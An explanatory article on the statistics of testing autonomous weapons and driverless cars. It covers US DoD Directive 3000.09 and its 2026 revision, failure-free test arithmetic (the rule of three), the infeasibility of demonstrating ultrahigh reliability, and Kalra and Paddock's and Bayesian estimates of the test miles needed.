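# What testing can and cannot show about the reliability of autonomous weapons in rare and novel conditions

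## What weapon testing has to establish

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. Before fielding one, a military carries out test and evaluation (T&E), the trials and analysis it uses to decide whether a system works and is fit for use. Autonomy makes T&E harder because software now makes choices that a soldier used to make on the spot, and a test range can reproduce only some of the battlefield conditions in which it will make them.

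A commander might use drones to hunt rocket launchers behind the enemy's front line. On about four flights in ten, enemy jamming cuts the radio link to the operator before the drone reaches its target. Older drones were useless once they lost the link. The new model has software that continues the mission. It then searches a square two kilometers on a side, compares the camera picture with stored images of launchers, and dives on a match, and nobody can call it off. The commander has to decide whether to send it and wants to know how often it will fail, either by flying past a launcher in plain view or by diving on something else, such as a tractor.

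### Which weapons count as autonomous

US policy, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that meets this definition is autonomous even if an operator is watching and could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

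So if the operator marks one particular launcher on the screen before the link drops, and the drone only has to fly the rest of the way, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the order is to attack any launcher of a certain model inside the square, it is autonomous, because a model of vehicle does not count as a "specific target group" under the directive. The airframe and most of the software could be identical in both cases. The commander's drone has to search for itself and is therefore autonomous. (The term remains contested. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what it means.)

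### How militaries test them

Developmental testing checks a system against its specification while engineers are still working on it. For the drone, they might measure the distance at which the software recognizes a launcher, or the delay before it starts its own search when the link drops. Engineers typically vary a few things at a time on an instrumented range and fix the faults they find. In operational testing, real users operate the system in realistic conditions before it is fielded. Soldiers with ordinary training launch the drone against mock launchers scattered among decoys and civilian vehicles, another team plays the enemy and jams their signals, and evaluators score the whole mission.

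If developers fix a drone's software after every tenth flight, each version has a record of only ten flights, however many flights the drone makes in total. Operational tests use a more settled version, but they tend to include few flights because each one requires range time and crews and often destroys the aircraft.

In the United States, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and a separate test office oversees operational testing. Under the Department of Defense directive, their work continues after fielding. Testers must check that software changes have not degraded critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more testing.

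### What US policy requires

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and tactics, these checks and tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt, and that it is robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get new input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link cannot get new input, so it must break off.

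The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons sets no maximum failure rate and no level of statistical confidence; it uses "confidence" in the everyday sense. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also requires the standard of testing to fit the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack.

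Leaving the number out is defensible, because a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a drone that hunts vehicles near a village should not have to meet the same figure. But without a number, two reviewers can both apply the directive correctly to the same test record and still disagree about whether it suffices. Outsiders cannot easily find out how reviewers have settled such disagreements because, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

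The directive defines failure broadly, to include malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A drone that returned to base whenever a target was uncertain would never hit a tractor by mistake, but it would not pass because it would not meet those objectives.

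The commander's drone would also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are certain weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons outright. The think tank CSIS made the same point about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and added that it did not require a "human in the loop" either. The 2023 version keeps the looser standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

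That text was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). On June 5, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. In late July, Tan was still arguing about what the update should contain. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

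The dispute over the revision is partly about testing. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing and orders officials to draw up standard test methods for AI in national security. A week after the signing, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary asking what would offset the risks if the revision compressed testing. Gallego worried about friendly fire and civilian deaths, including incidents that an adversary could deliberately provoke by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

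The Pentagon is under pressure to move quickly, as it wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officials also conceded, in an October report by a congressional watchdog, that AI weapons and projects do not always adhere closely to the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

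### Reliability in numbers

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure, per use or per hour, under stated conditions. Those conditions include an operating envelope and an operational profile. The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. For the drone, this might be daylight, winds up to 12 meters per second, and temperatures from −15 to 40 °C. Makers of driverless cars call this range the operational design domain. The operational profile is the mix of conditions the system will encounter in use, with the frequency of each. Calculating a failure rate requires the profile as well, because the envelope gives only the limits.

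Suppose the commander's staff expect the following mix over the coming season. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Share of missions | Failure rate in that condition | Contribution to overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link intact | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Link cut, clear view | 35% | 4% | 1.4% |
| Link cut, fog | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Link cut, fresh snow | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| **All missions** | **100%** | | **3.5%** |

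Each contribution is the share multiplied by the failure rate, and the contributions add up to an overall failure rate of 3.5 percent, or a reliability of 96.5 percent per mission. If the brigade moves north, where snow accounts for 30 percent of missions and the clear-view share with the link cut falls to 6 percent, the overall failure rate rises to about 17 percent. The drone is unchanged, but it is less reliable there because reliability depends on both the system and the profile.

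In practice nobody has the third column, so testers have to estimate failure rates from flights. Suppose the drone flies 30 test missions, drawn at random from the original profile, and fails in none of them. This is called a failure-free test. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, the chance of 30 clean flights would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4 percent, and it would be lower for any worse drone. Testers who declare the failure rate to be below 10 percent after 30 clean flights will therefore seldom be wrong, and they can attach a confidence level of 95 percent to that bound.

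That 95 percent means that if the testers repeated the whole trial many times, the method would give a correct bound at least 95 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular drone is safe. Thirty flights without a failure give the same bound for a drone whose design has been in service for years as for one whose developers rewrote the software last week, though a sensible commander would trust the first more.

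A bound of one failure in ten is weak. Tighter bounds need far more testing. For driverless cars, a well-known estimate of the testing needed ranges from hundreds of millions to billions of miles.

### Rare conditions and novel conditions

Fresh snow in the table is a rare condition, meaning one that is part of the operational profile but occurs so seldom that few or no tests include it. Snow occurs on 1 percent of missions, so the chance that 30 flights drawn from the original profile include no snow is 0.99^30, or about 74 percent. The 10 percent bound still holds, because snow can cause failures in at most 1 percent of missions. But the tests may provide no information about the failure rate in snow, which is the rate the commander needs when it has snowed.

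Still, the staff know that it snows and roughly how often. They can wait for snow and fly extra tests in it, or keep the drone on the ground when it falls. Rare conditions require money and attention, but testers can plan for them.

Suppose farmers near the front start welding metal cages over their tractors to protect them from stray drones. From above, a caged tractor looks much like a rocket launcher. This is a novel condition, one that no one put in the operational profile or that did not exist when the system was tested. The table has no share or failure rate for it, so the sum leaves it out. Another hundred thousand flights drawn from the old profile would not include a caged tractor. The operating envelope doesn't help either, because the day may be bright, mild and windless, well within every limit the makers specified.

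Whether a condition is rare or novel depends on what people know, so the classification can change. Once someone reports the cages, the staff can add a row to the table, build a few mock-ups and test the drone against them, but they will still have to guess at that row's share. Past winters give a fair idea of how often it will snow, but the enemy chooses how often to use a disguise or a new kind of decoy, and will use it often if it works. This makes a weapon's profile less certain than a car's, even where every row is known.

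The White House memorandum makes a similar distinction. It defines "reliability" as performance without failure "under given conditions" and "robustness" as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Rare conditions fall under reliability, while novel ones mostly call for robustness, for which the memorandum gives no measure.

The Department of Defense directive deals with unforeseen problems mainly by requiring preparations to respond to them. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must verify that someone will monitor for changes in the environment that could contribute to failures, and that programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly. Both measures shorten the time during which drones repeat an error such as hitting tractors, but neither predicts the first such error. Crews also have little to monitor when a drone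 loses its link and then explodes.

### Three claims that sound alike

After 30 clean flights the test staff might tell the commander any of the following:

- The drone failed in no test.
- Its failure rate is below 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence.
- It will cope with situations that nobody foresaw.

In conversation these run together easily. They need quite different support.

The logbook shows that the drone did not fail in any of its 30 test flights, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. The drone in the table, which fails on about one mission in 29, would complete 30 flights without a failure about one time in three.

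Applying the bound on the failure rate to future missions requires four assumptions. The test flights must be a fair sample of the operational profile. The deployed drone must have the same hardware and software as the one tested. One flight's outcome must not depend on another's. Evaluators must also recognize failures, including those that may look like successes, such as when a drone destroys the right launcher after mistaking it for something else. If the brigade moves north in November, the test flights no longer match the missions, and the staff have to withdraw the 10 percent bound even though the drone hasn't changed.

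Testers cannot use the 30 flights to calculate how likely the claim about unforeseen situations is to be true. They can gather some evidence for it, for instance by testing the drone in a few conditions they have hidden from its developers. If it handles smoke, netting and burnt-out vehicles that its developers never prepared it for, a commander has some reason to expect it to handle the next surprise too. But the enemy will choose different surprises from the testers, with the drone's weaknesses in mind, and there is no known population of future surprises from which the testers could have drawn a fair sample. They therefore cannot attach a confidence level to this evidence, though it may reasonably influence the commander's judgment.

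## How much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

Thirty flights without a failure support the claim that a drone fails at most once in ten flights. For a drone that searches for targets near a village, a commander may want a limit of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and engineers who build flight controls for airliners aim for failure rates millions of times lower than that. A short calculation shows how much testing each claim needs.

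### From a failure rate to a test length

Testers can describe software failures with a rate because the failures appear random to an observer, even though a program does not wear out and, if it fails on a certain input, will fail on that input every time until someone repairs it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, attributes the uncertainty to the environment, because nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will turn up. The drone's software might misread a launcher under a low winter sun every time, but the sun, the launcher and the camera angle coincide only now and then.

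If a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, its probability of completing a t-hour test without failure is exp(−λt), where exp is the exponential function. To see why, we can divide the test into a large number n of short slices. The system fails in each slice with a probability of about λt/n, so it gets through all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λt) as n grows. A system that fails once per 100 hours on average therefore has a 37 percent chance (exp(−1)) of running for 100 hours without failure and a 5 percent chance (exp(−3)) of running for 300.

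To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some limit λ, testers need a test long enough that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 5 percent of the time. Setting that system's chance of passing, exp(−λt), equal to 0.05 gives λt = ln 20, or about 2.996, so the test must last about 3/λ hours without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Equivalently, t hours without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/t on the failure rate.

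The unit can be hours, miles or flights. For the drone, 3 divided by 30 flights is the familiar 10 percent. (The exact figure for separate flights is 9.5 percent, and the gap disappears as rates get smaller.)

Using another confidence level, C, changes only the multiplier, which is −ln(1 − C). It is 0.7 at 50 percent confidence, 2.3 at 90 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence makes the test about 50 percent longer, while requiring a failure rate ten times lower makes it ten times as long. The length of the test therefore depends far more on the required failure rate than on the confidence level.

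### When the test includes a failure

A test with one failure can still support the same claim, but it must run longer. The chance of at most one failure in t hours is exp(−λt) × (1 + λt), which falls to 5 percent when λt reaches 4.74. Testers who see one failure therefore need about 4.7/λ hours in total. Each further failure adds to this total.

| Failures in the test | Hours needed to claim a rate below λ (95% confidence) |
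|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/λ |
| 1 | 4.7/λ |
| 2 | 6.3/λ |
| 3 | 7.8/λ |
| 10 | 17.0/λ |

Testers have to choose their row before they start. Suppose they plan for 3/λ hours, see one failure, and then extend the test to 4.7/λ hours. A system exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and it will pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Good systems also often fail short tests. If the drone's true failure rate is a third of the limit, it has a 37 percent chance of completing a failure-free test of 3/λ. To have a 95 percent chance, it would need a failure rate of about a sixtieth of the limit. A test that tolerates three failures would pass the same drone about 74 percent of the time, but it takes 2.6 times as long. So a decent drone may well fail if its program manager can afford only the short test, and a bigger budget would improve its chances by paying for a longer one.

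### Rates that no test can reach

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) applies this kind of arithmetic to computers whose failure can kill, such as those that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Designers of such systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ (one in ten million to one in a billion) for a mission of one to ten hours.

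In the strictest case, the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, so the average time between failures is about 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure.

| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They noted that budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten units. These durations are too short, because one failure at about the expected time gives little information about the failure rate. By the rule of three, a failure-free demonstration at 95 percent confidence would take three times as long, or about 3.4 million years for one unit.

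Engineers may still achieve such reliability. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability a system achieves from the reliability anyone can demonstrate before it enters service. He gives the example of recent civil aircraft, whose safety records bore out engineers' earlier claims. But equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket, and no test program of practical length could have distinguished the two cases at the level of 10⁻⁹.

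### Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed

Developers fix faults as they find them, so they usually have a record of the program improving. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to that record and extends it to predict the latest version's failure rate without testing that version from scratch. This appears to save most of the test time.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second and must meet the ten-hour requirement needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line continued that far, developers would reach this level after removing 23 bugs. But rarer bugs take longer to appear, and finding the 23rd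 alone would take about 340,000 years of running time. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight across more than eleven orders of magnitude for which nobody has data.

Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Its average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after the 40th failure and 1,054 seconds after the 130th. That is about 3.7 times longer, but reaching it took nearly 12 times as much total testing time. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood cites IBM data on nine software products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once every 5,000 years. A program with a thousand such faults would fail about every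 five years, and fixing any one of them would make no visible difference.

The other problem with growth models is that the last repair may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier record doesn't limit how bad that fault might be. For safety-critical systems, Littlewood conservatively advises treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the repair. Testers would then need another 3/λ of failure-free operation.

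### Running several programs in parallel

Hardware engineers get very high reliability from mediocre parts by duplicating them. Software engineers can do something similar by having separate teams write three programs from the same specification and using the majority output, so the system fails only if at least two programs are wrong on the same input.

If a system takes the majority vote of three programs, and each fails with probability p on a given input, independently of the others, the system fails with a probability of about 3p². With p at one in a million and one vote per second, the system's failure rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the independence assumption holds, a modest amount of testing on each program is enough to support that figure.

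This result depends on the programs failing independently. Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the failure probability in this example could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred per hour. Testers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, and in an ultrareliable system, joint failures must be as rare as the system failures they were trying to avoid measuring. Suppose single programs fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and pairs fail together at 10⁻⁷. Testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs fail independently and calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which would be too low by a factor of more than 300.

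There is evidence that programs do fail together. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently, and other experimenters found the same. One cause is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Another, which Littlewood gives, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too, even if the programmers never met. For a target-recognition program, a hard input might be an image of a launcher half hidden by smoke.

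Experiments show that redundancy with voting still makes systems more reliable, but testers cannot tell by how much in a particular case without the long test. Littlewood suggests that one design might avoid that test, in which a complex main system has a backup so simple that engineers might prove it free of faults. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 percent chance that the backup has any flaw, the chance that both fail on a given demand is one in a million. This calculation also assumes independence, but the assumption is more plausible because it concerns whether the backup has any flaw, rather than whether two flawed programs fail at the same moment.

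### What a clean record predicts

A commander may care less about a bound on the failure rate than about whether the system will run for the next month without failing. In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found that, to someone with no prior knowledge of the system, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another t hours without one.

If we treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible before the test, then after t hours without failure the weight on each rate becomes proportional to exp(−λt), since a system with a high rate would probably have failed by now. At a given rate, the chance of surviving another s hours is exp(−λs). Averaging this chance over all rates with their new weights gives the integral of exp(−λ(t + s)) over λ divided by the integral of exp(−λt), which equals t/(t + s). When s equals t, the chance is one half.

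For the drone, the equivalent calculation gives about an even chance that 30 clean flights will be followed by 30 more. To be 99 percent sure of the next 30, the staff would first need roughly 3,000 clean flights. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight requires 10 billion clean hours beforehand, the same figure that Butler and Finelli's table starts with.

The weakness here is the starting assumption that all failure rates are equally plausible. It gives considerable weight to very high failure rates, and few real weapons reach their trials with nothing known about them. Statisticians who use Bayesian methods start from earlier evidence instead, which can shorten the test if the evidence is sound. But the even chance of surviving another t hours does not depend entirely on the starting weights. After t hours without failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 50 percent confidence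 is 0.69/t, and a system with exactly that rate would also survive another t hours half the time.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel before anyone could show statistically that they were as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the US road death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles).

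For a failure-free demonstration at 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the rule of three gives 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need 12.5 years to reach that total. This hypothetical fleet was larger than any they knew of. Google had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then. Its successor, Waymo, has since driven far more.

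Human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles. A car twice as safe would still have a 78 percent chance of causing at least one, and so of failing a failure-free test of that length. Kalra and Paddock therefore treated 275 million miles as a lower limit and went on to analyze cars that sometimes cause deaths.

Suppose regulators want to know the death rate to within 20 percent. Random variation in a count of x deaths is about √x, so at 95 percent confidence the relative error is 1.96/√x. Reducing that error to 0.2 takes 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to accumulate that many, which would take about 400 years.

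Proving that a car is better than a human driver is harder still. If the human rate is λ₀ and the car's true rate is λ₁, the distance needed is

n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here z₁ is 1.645, which gives a car no safer than a human at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and z₂ is 0.842, which gives a safer car an 80 percent chance. A car that is 20 percent safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, would need 11 billion miles of testing, which would take the fleet roughly 500 years. Leaving out z₂ cuts this to 5 billion miles and 225 years, figures that people often quote, but the safer car would then pass only half the time. Small improvements take far more miles to prove because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. A car 5 percent safer than a human would need 215 billion miles, which would take the fleet nearly 10,000 years.

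Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same fleet can say something about them much sooner. Kalra and Paddock's results for all three are:

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
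| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The right-hand column can stand in for the left only if the ratio of crashes to deaths is stable. It may not be, because a machine that rarely has minor crashes may still occasionally make a lethal mistake that people would not.

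Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that Kalra and Paddock, like engineers at Mobileye and Volvo who had produced similar estimates, used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when fatal crashes are few. The objection is right, but it matters little for a 20 percent improvement, where the test would record about a hundred deaths. It matters a lot for very safe cars. For a car 90 percent safer than a human driver, the formula above gives about 70 million miles, which is too low, since even a car with no fatal crashes would need 275 million. An exact calculation that allows for one death gives about 435 million.

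Regulators could shorten the test by asking only for evidence that a car is at most slightly worse than a human driver, while expecting it to be better. If they tolerated a rate up to 10 percent above the human rate, and the car was really 20 percent safer, the required distance would fall from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion. That is still too far for a test fleet to drive.

The human benchmark could also change during a 12-year trial. American traffic deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that the human rate varies greatly with circumstances, which gives companies an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, such as comparing their cars' record in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones.

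### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these figures depend on the same assumptions as the drone's 10 percent bound, including that trials are independent, the system doesn't change and test conditions match the operational profile. The formula still produces a number when an assumption is false, so the problem can't be detected from the result alone.

Trials are least likely to be independent on a test range. Thirty flights over the same field on one afternoon share the same light, wind and mock-ups. If the drone's software fails in low sun and the sun is high that afternoon, the 30 flights amount to little more than one trial of how lighting affects it. Repeating an identical input adds even less evidence, because a deterministic program gives the same output each time. Similarly, 100 cars gather evidence 100 times as fast as one car only if they meet different situations.

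The rate λ also has to stay constant during a mission. If a fault appears only after the computer has been running for nine hours, a thousand one-hour tests will miss it. Butler and Finelli point out that if the rate varies, testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage of the mission, which takes more testing than estimating one constant rate.

Software updates are the biggest problem for a long test. Koopman calls the 2016 calculation dated, partly because each update, perhaps weekly, potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars drives about 420,000 miles in a week. If each update reset the count, a week without a death would put an upper bound on the death rate of about 700 per 100 million miles, some 650 times the human rate. In practice, most updates leave most of the software unchanged, and it would be unreasonable to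 discard all the earlier miles because of a change to the route display. But engineers have to judge how many of the old miles still count, because the formula can't be used to work that out.

Testing must match the operational profile. Kalra and Paddock note that if 10 percent of human driving takes place in snow, 10 percent of the test miles must too.

### Claims within reach

Testing cannot feasibly demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but the same formula shows that weaker claims are practical to test. At 95 percent confidence, showing that the failure rate is below one in a hundred takes about 300 failure-free trials, and showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. For a system that runs continuously, showing a rate below one failure per 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten units could complete in about four months.

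Tests can also go faster if the system has to act only occasionally. Butler and Finelli considered a computer that handles one input a day, where each input can be run and checked in a tenth of a second. Testers would need only 1.3 years, on average, to see a failure in a system at the 10⁻⁹ level. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs every second, and because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

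The software that shuts down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station is a protection system, so it acts only on demand. It was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Littlewood recounts that the software was tested intensively, but the test cases were not representative of the demands it would meet in operation, so the assessors could not derive a failure rate from the results. They used expert judgment of all the evidence to agree on one in 1,000, which was enough once engineers had re-examined the safety of the wider plant. Supporting a claim of one in 1,000 at 99 percent confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, and one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test on the larger of these scales.

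Many military requirements are far looser than that. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75 percent chance of completing an 18-hour mission without a failure. This corresponds to an average of 62.5 hours between failures, since exp(−18/62.5) is 0.75. By the rule of three, demonstrating that average at 95 percent confidence would take about 190 failure-free hours. At 80 percent confidence, it would take about 100.

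## What earlier evidence and a real driverless fleet add

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies when a clean driving record is the only evidence of a car's safety. Engineers usually have some evidence from the car's design and from simulation before its first road test, and they can count injuries long before they can count deaths. A driverless fleet has also now driven almost 275 million miles.

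### Starting from what engineers already know

Bayesian methods can use earlier evidence by giving more starting weight to the failure rates it supports. But when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on those weights, and nobody can justify a separate weight for every possible rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires an assessor to state only one belief that the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many sets of weights fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

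If nobody dies during the test, the most pessimistic weights fall on only two death rates: a 90 percent probability that the car is exactly 100 times safer than a human driver, and a 10 percent probability that it is very slightly more dangerous. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect, because a much worse one would probably cause a death early in the test.

Before the test, then, the odds are 9 to 1 that the car is the safe one. To be 95 percent sure, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to improve them by a factor of 19/9, or 2.11. Let p be the human death rate per mile (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) and ε the rate of the safer car (1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰). The two cars complete n miles without a death with probabilities exp(−pn) and exp(−εn), so a clean test multiplies the odds by exp((p − ε)n). Setting this equal to 2.11 gives

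n = ln(2.11) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance, but the two 95 percent figures mean different things. Theirs is a confidence level, while this one is the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, given the assessor's starting belief.

The saving depends on the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues calculated the 10 and 90 percent rows below, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

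| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 95 percent confident before testing needs no test, because they already hold the conclusion it would support, while a skeptic who starts at 10 percent needs far more driving than Kalra and Paddock asked for.

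The formula's result also depends on how much safer the engineers believe the car to be. If they are 90 percent sure only that it is at least 20 percent safer than a human driver, the formula gives 343 million miles, because a clean record hardly distinguishes such a car from a slightly dangerous one. No amount of clean driving will support a claim stronger than the engineers' target.

If there is one death, the requirement in the example rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas for Kalra and Paddock's test it would rise from 275 million to 435 million. The increase is larger in the example because the most pessimistic weights now put the 90 percent on a car so safe that it would almost never kill anyone, which makes the death look like strong evidence for the dangerous car. The 1.6 billion figure also depends on the lowest possible death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set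 at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. If it were 10⁻¹² instead, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. No one can measure which lowest rate is right, so the method is much easier to trust when there have been no deaths.

An assessor also needs good grounds for a figure like 90 percent. Engineers cannot check a learned driving program against its design as they check conventional software. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a separate system that brings the car to a safe stop. This system resembles Littlewood's simple backup, and it is simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods. But they say that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars is still an unsolved problem.

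Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ten ways to cut test mileage and found no standard method for turning expert knowledge, or experience with earlier vehicles, into a prior. Until one exists, they recommend giving every rate the same starting weight, which again requires the full test distance. Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the 2019 paper, similarly conceded in a 2025 email discussion to which Koopman also contributed that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

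The method is more useful when the reliability requirement is modest. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs. If assessors are 90 percent sure that it fails at most once in 10,000 miles, and want to claim only that it fails less than once in 1,000, they need about 830 miles without a failure instead of 3,000. Testers could cover either distance, so they can quantify the software's reliability even with little earlier evidence.

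### Inferring deaths from injuries

A driverless car that injures far fewer people than human drivers do seems unlikely to kill more, because a car that avoids ordinary crashes is probably good at avoiding fatal ones too. If so, testers can learn a lot about the death rate by counting injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

The death rate is the injury rate multiplied by the share of injuries that are fatal. Testers can measure a driverless car's injury rate fairly quickly, but the car has caused too few deaths for them to measure the fatal share, so they have to use figures from human driving. If a driverless car causes 80 percent fewer injuries than human drivers, but each injury is five times as likely to be fatal, its death rate is the same as theirs.

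Engineers use the same approach to test automatic emergency brakes, according to Betschinske and colleagues. They estimate how often the software wrongly predicts a collision, which happens much more often than the brakes engaging for no reason, and multiply that by the chance that such a prediction triggers the brakes. If each estimate holds with 97.5 percent confidence, the product holds with at least 95 percent confidence. Testers can save a lot of driving if they can take the chance of triggering the brakes from an earlier model. But that chance may differ between systems, and the review found no established way to adjust for the difference.

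The mix of crashes does change with driverless cars. Figures from Waymo imply that about 48 percent of the injury crashes involving its cars are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about 17 percent for human drivers on similar streets. Waymo's cars have almost eliminated intersection and single-vehicle injury crashes, but have only halved front-to-rear ones. The remaining crashes may well be less deadly on average. Either way, the share of crash injuries that are fatal may not be the same for these cars as for human drivers.

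Near misses are more common still, and researchers can use them to estimate how often collisions will happen. They record how close a car comes to hitting something, fit a curve to the closest approaches, and extend it to the point of contact. This method is a form of extreme value analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events more extreme than any yet observed. Betschinske and colleagues describe work on ordinary traffic in which it gave collision rates consistent with the official statistics after far less driving than a standard test would need, though the results depended strongly on how the researchers measured closeness.

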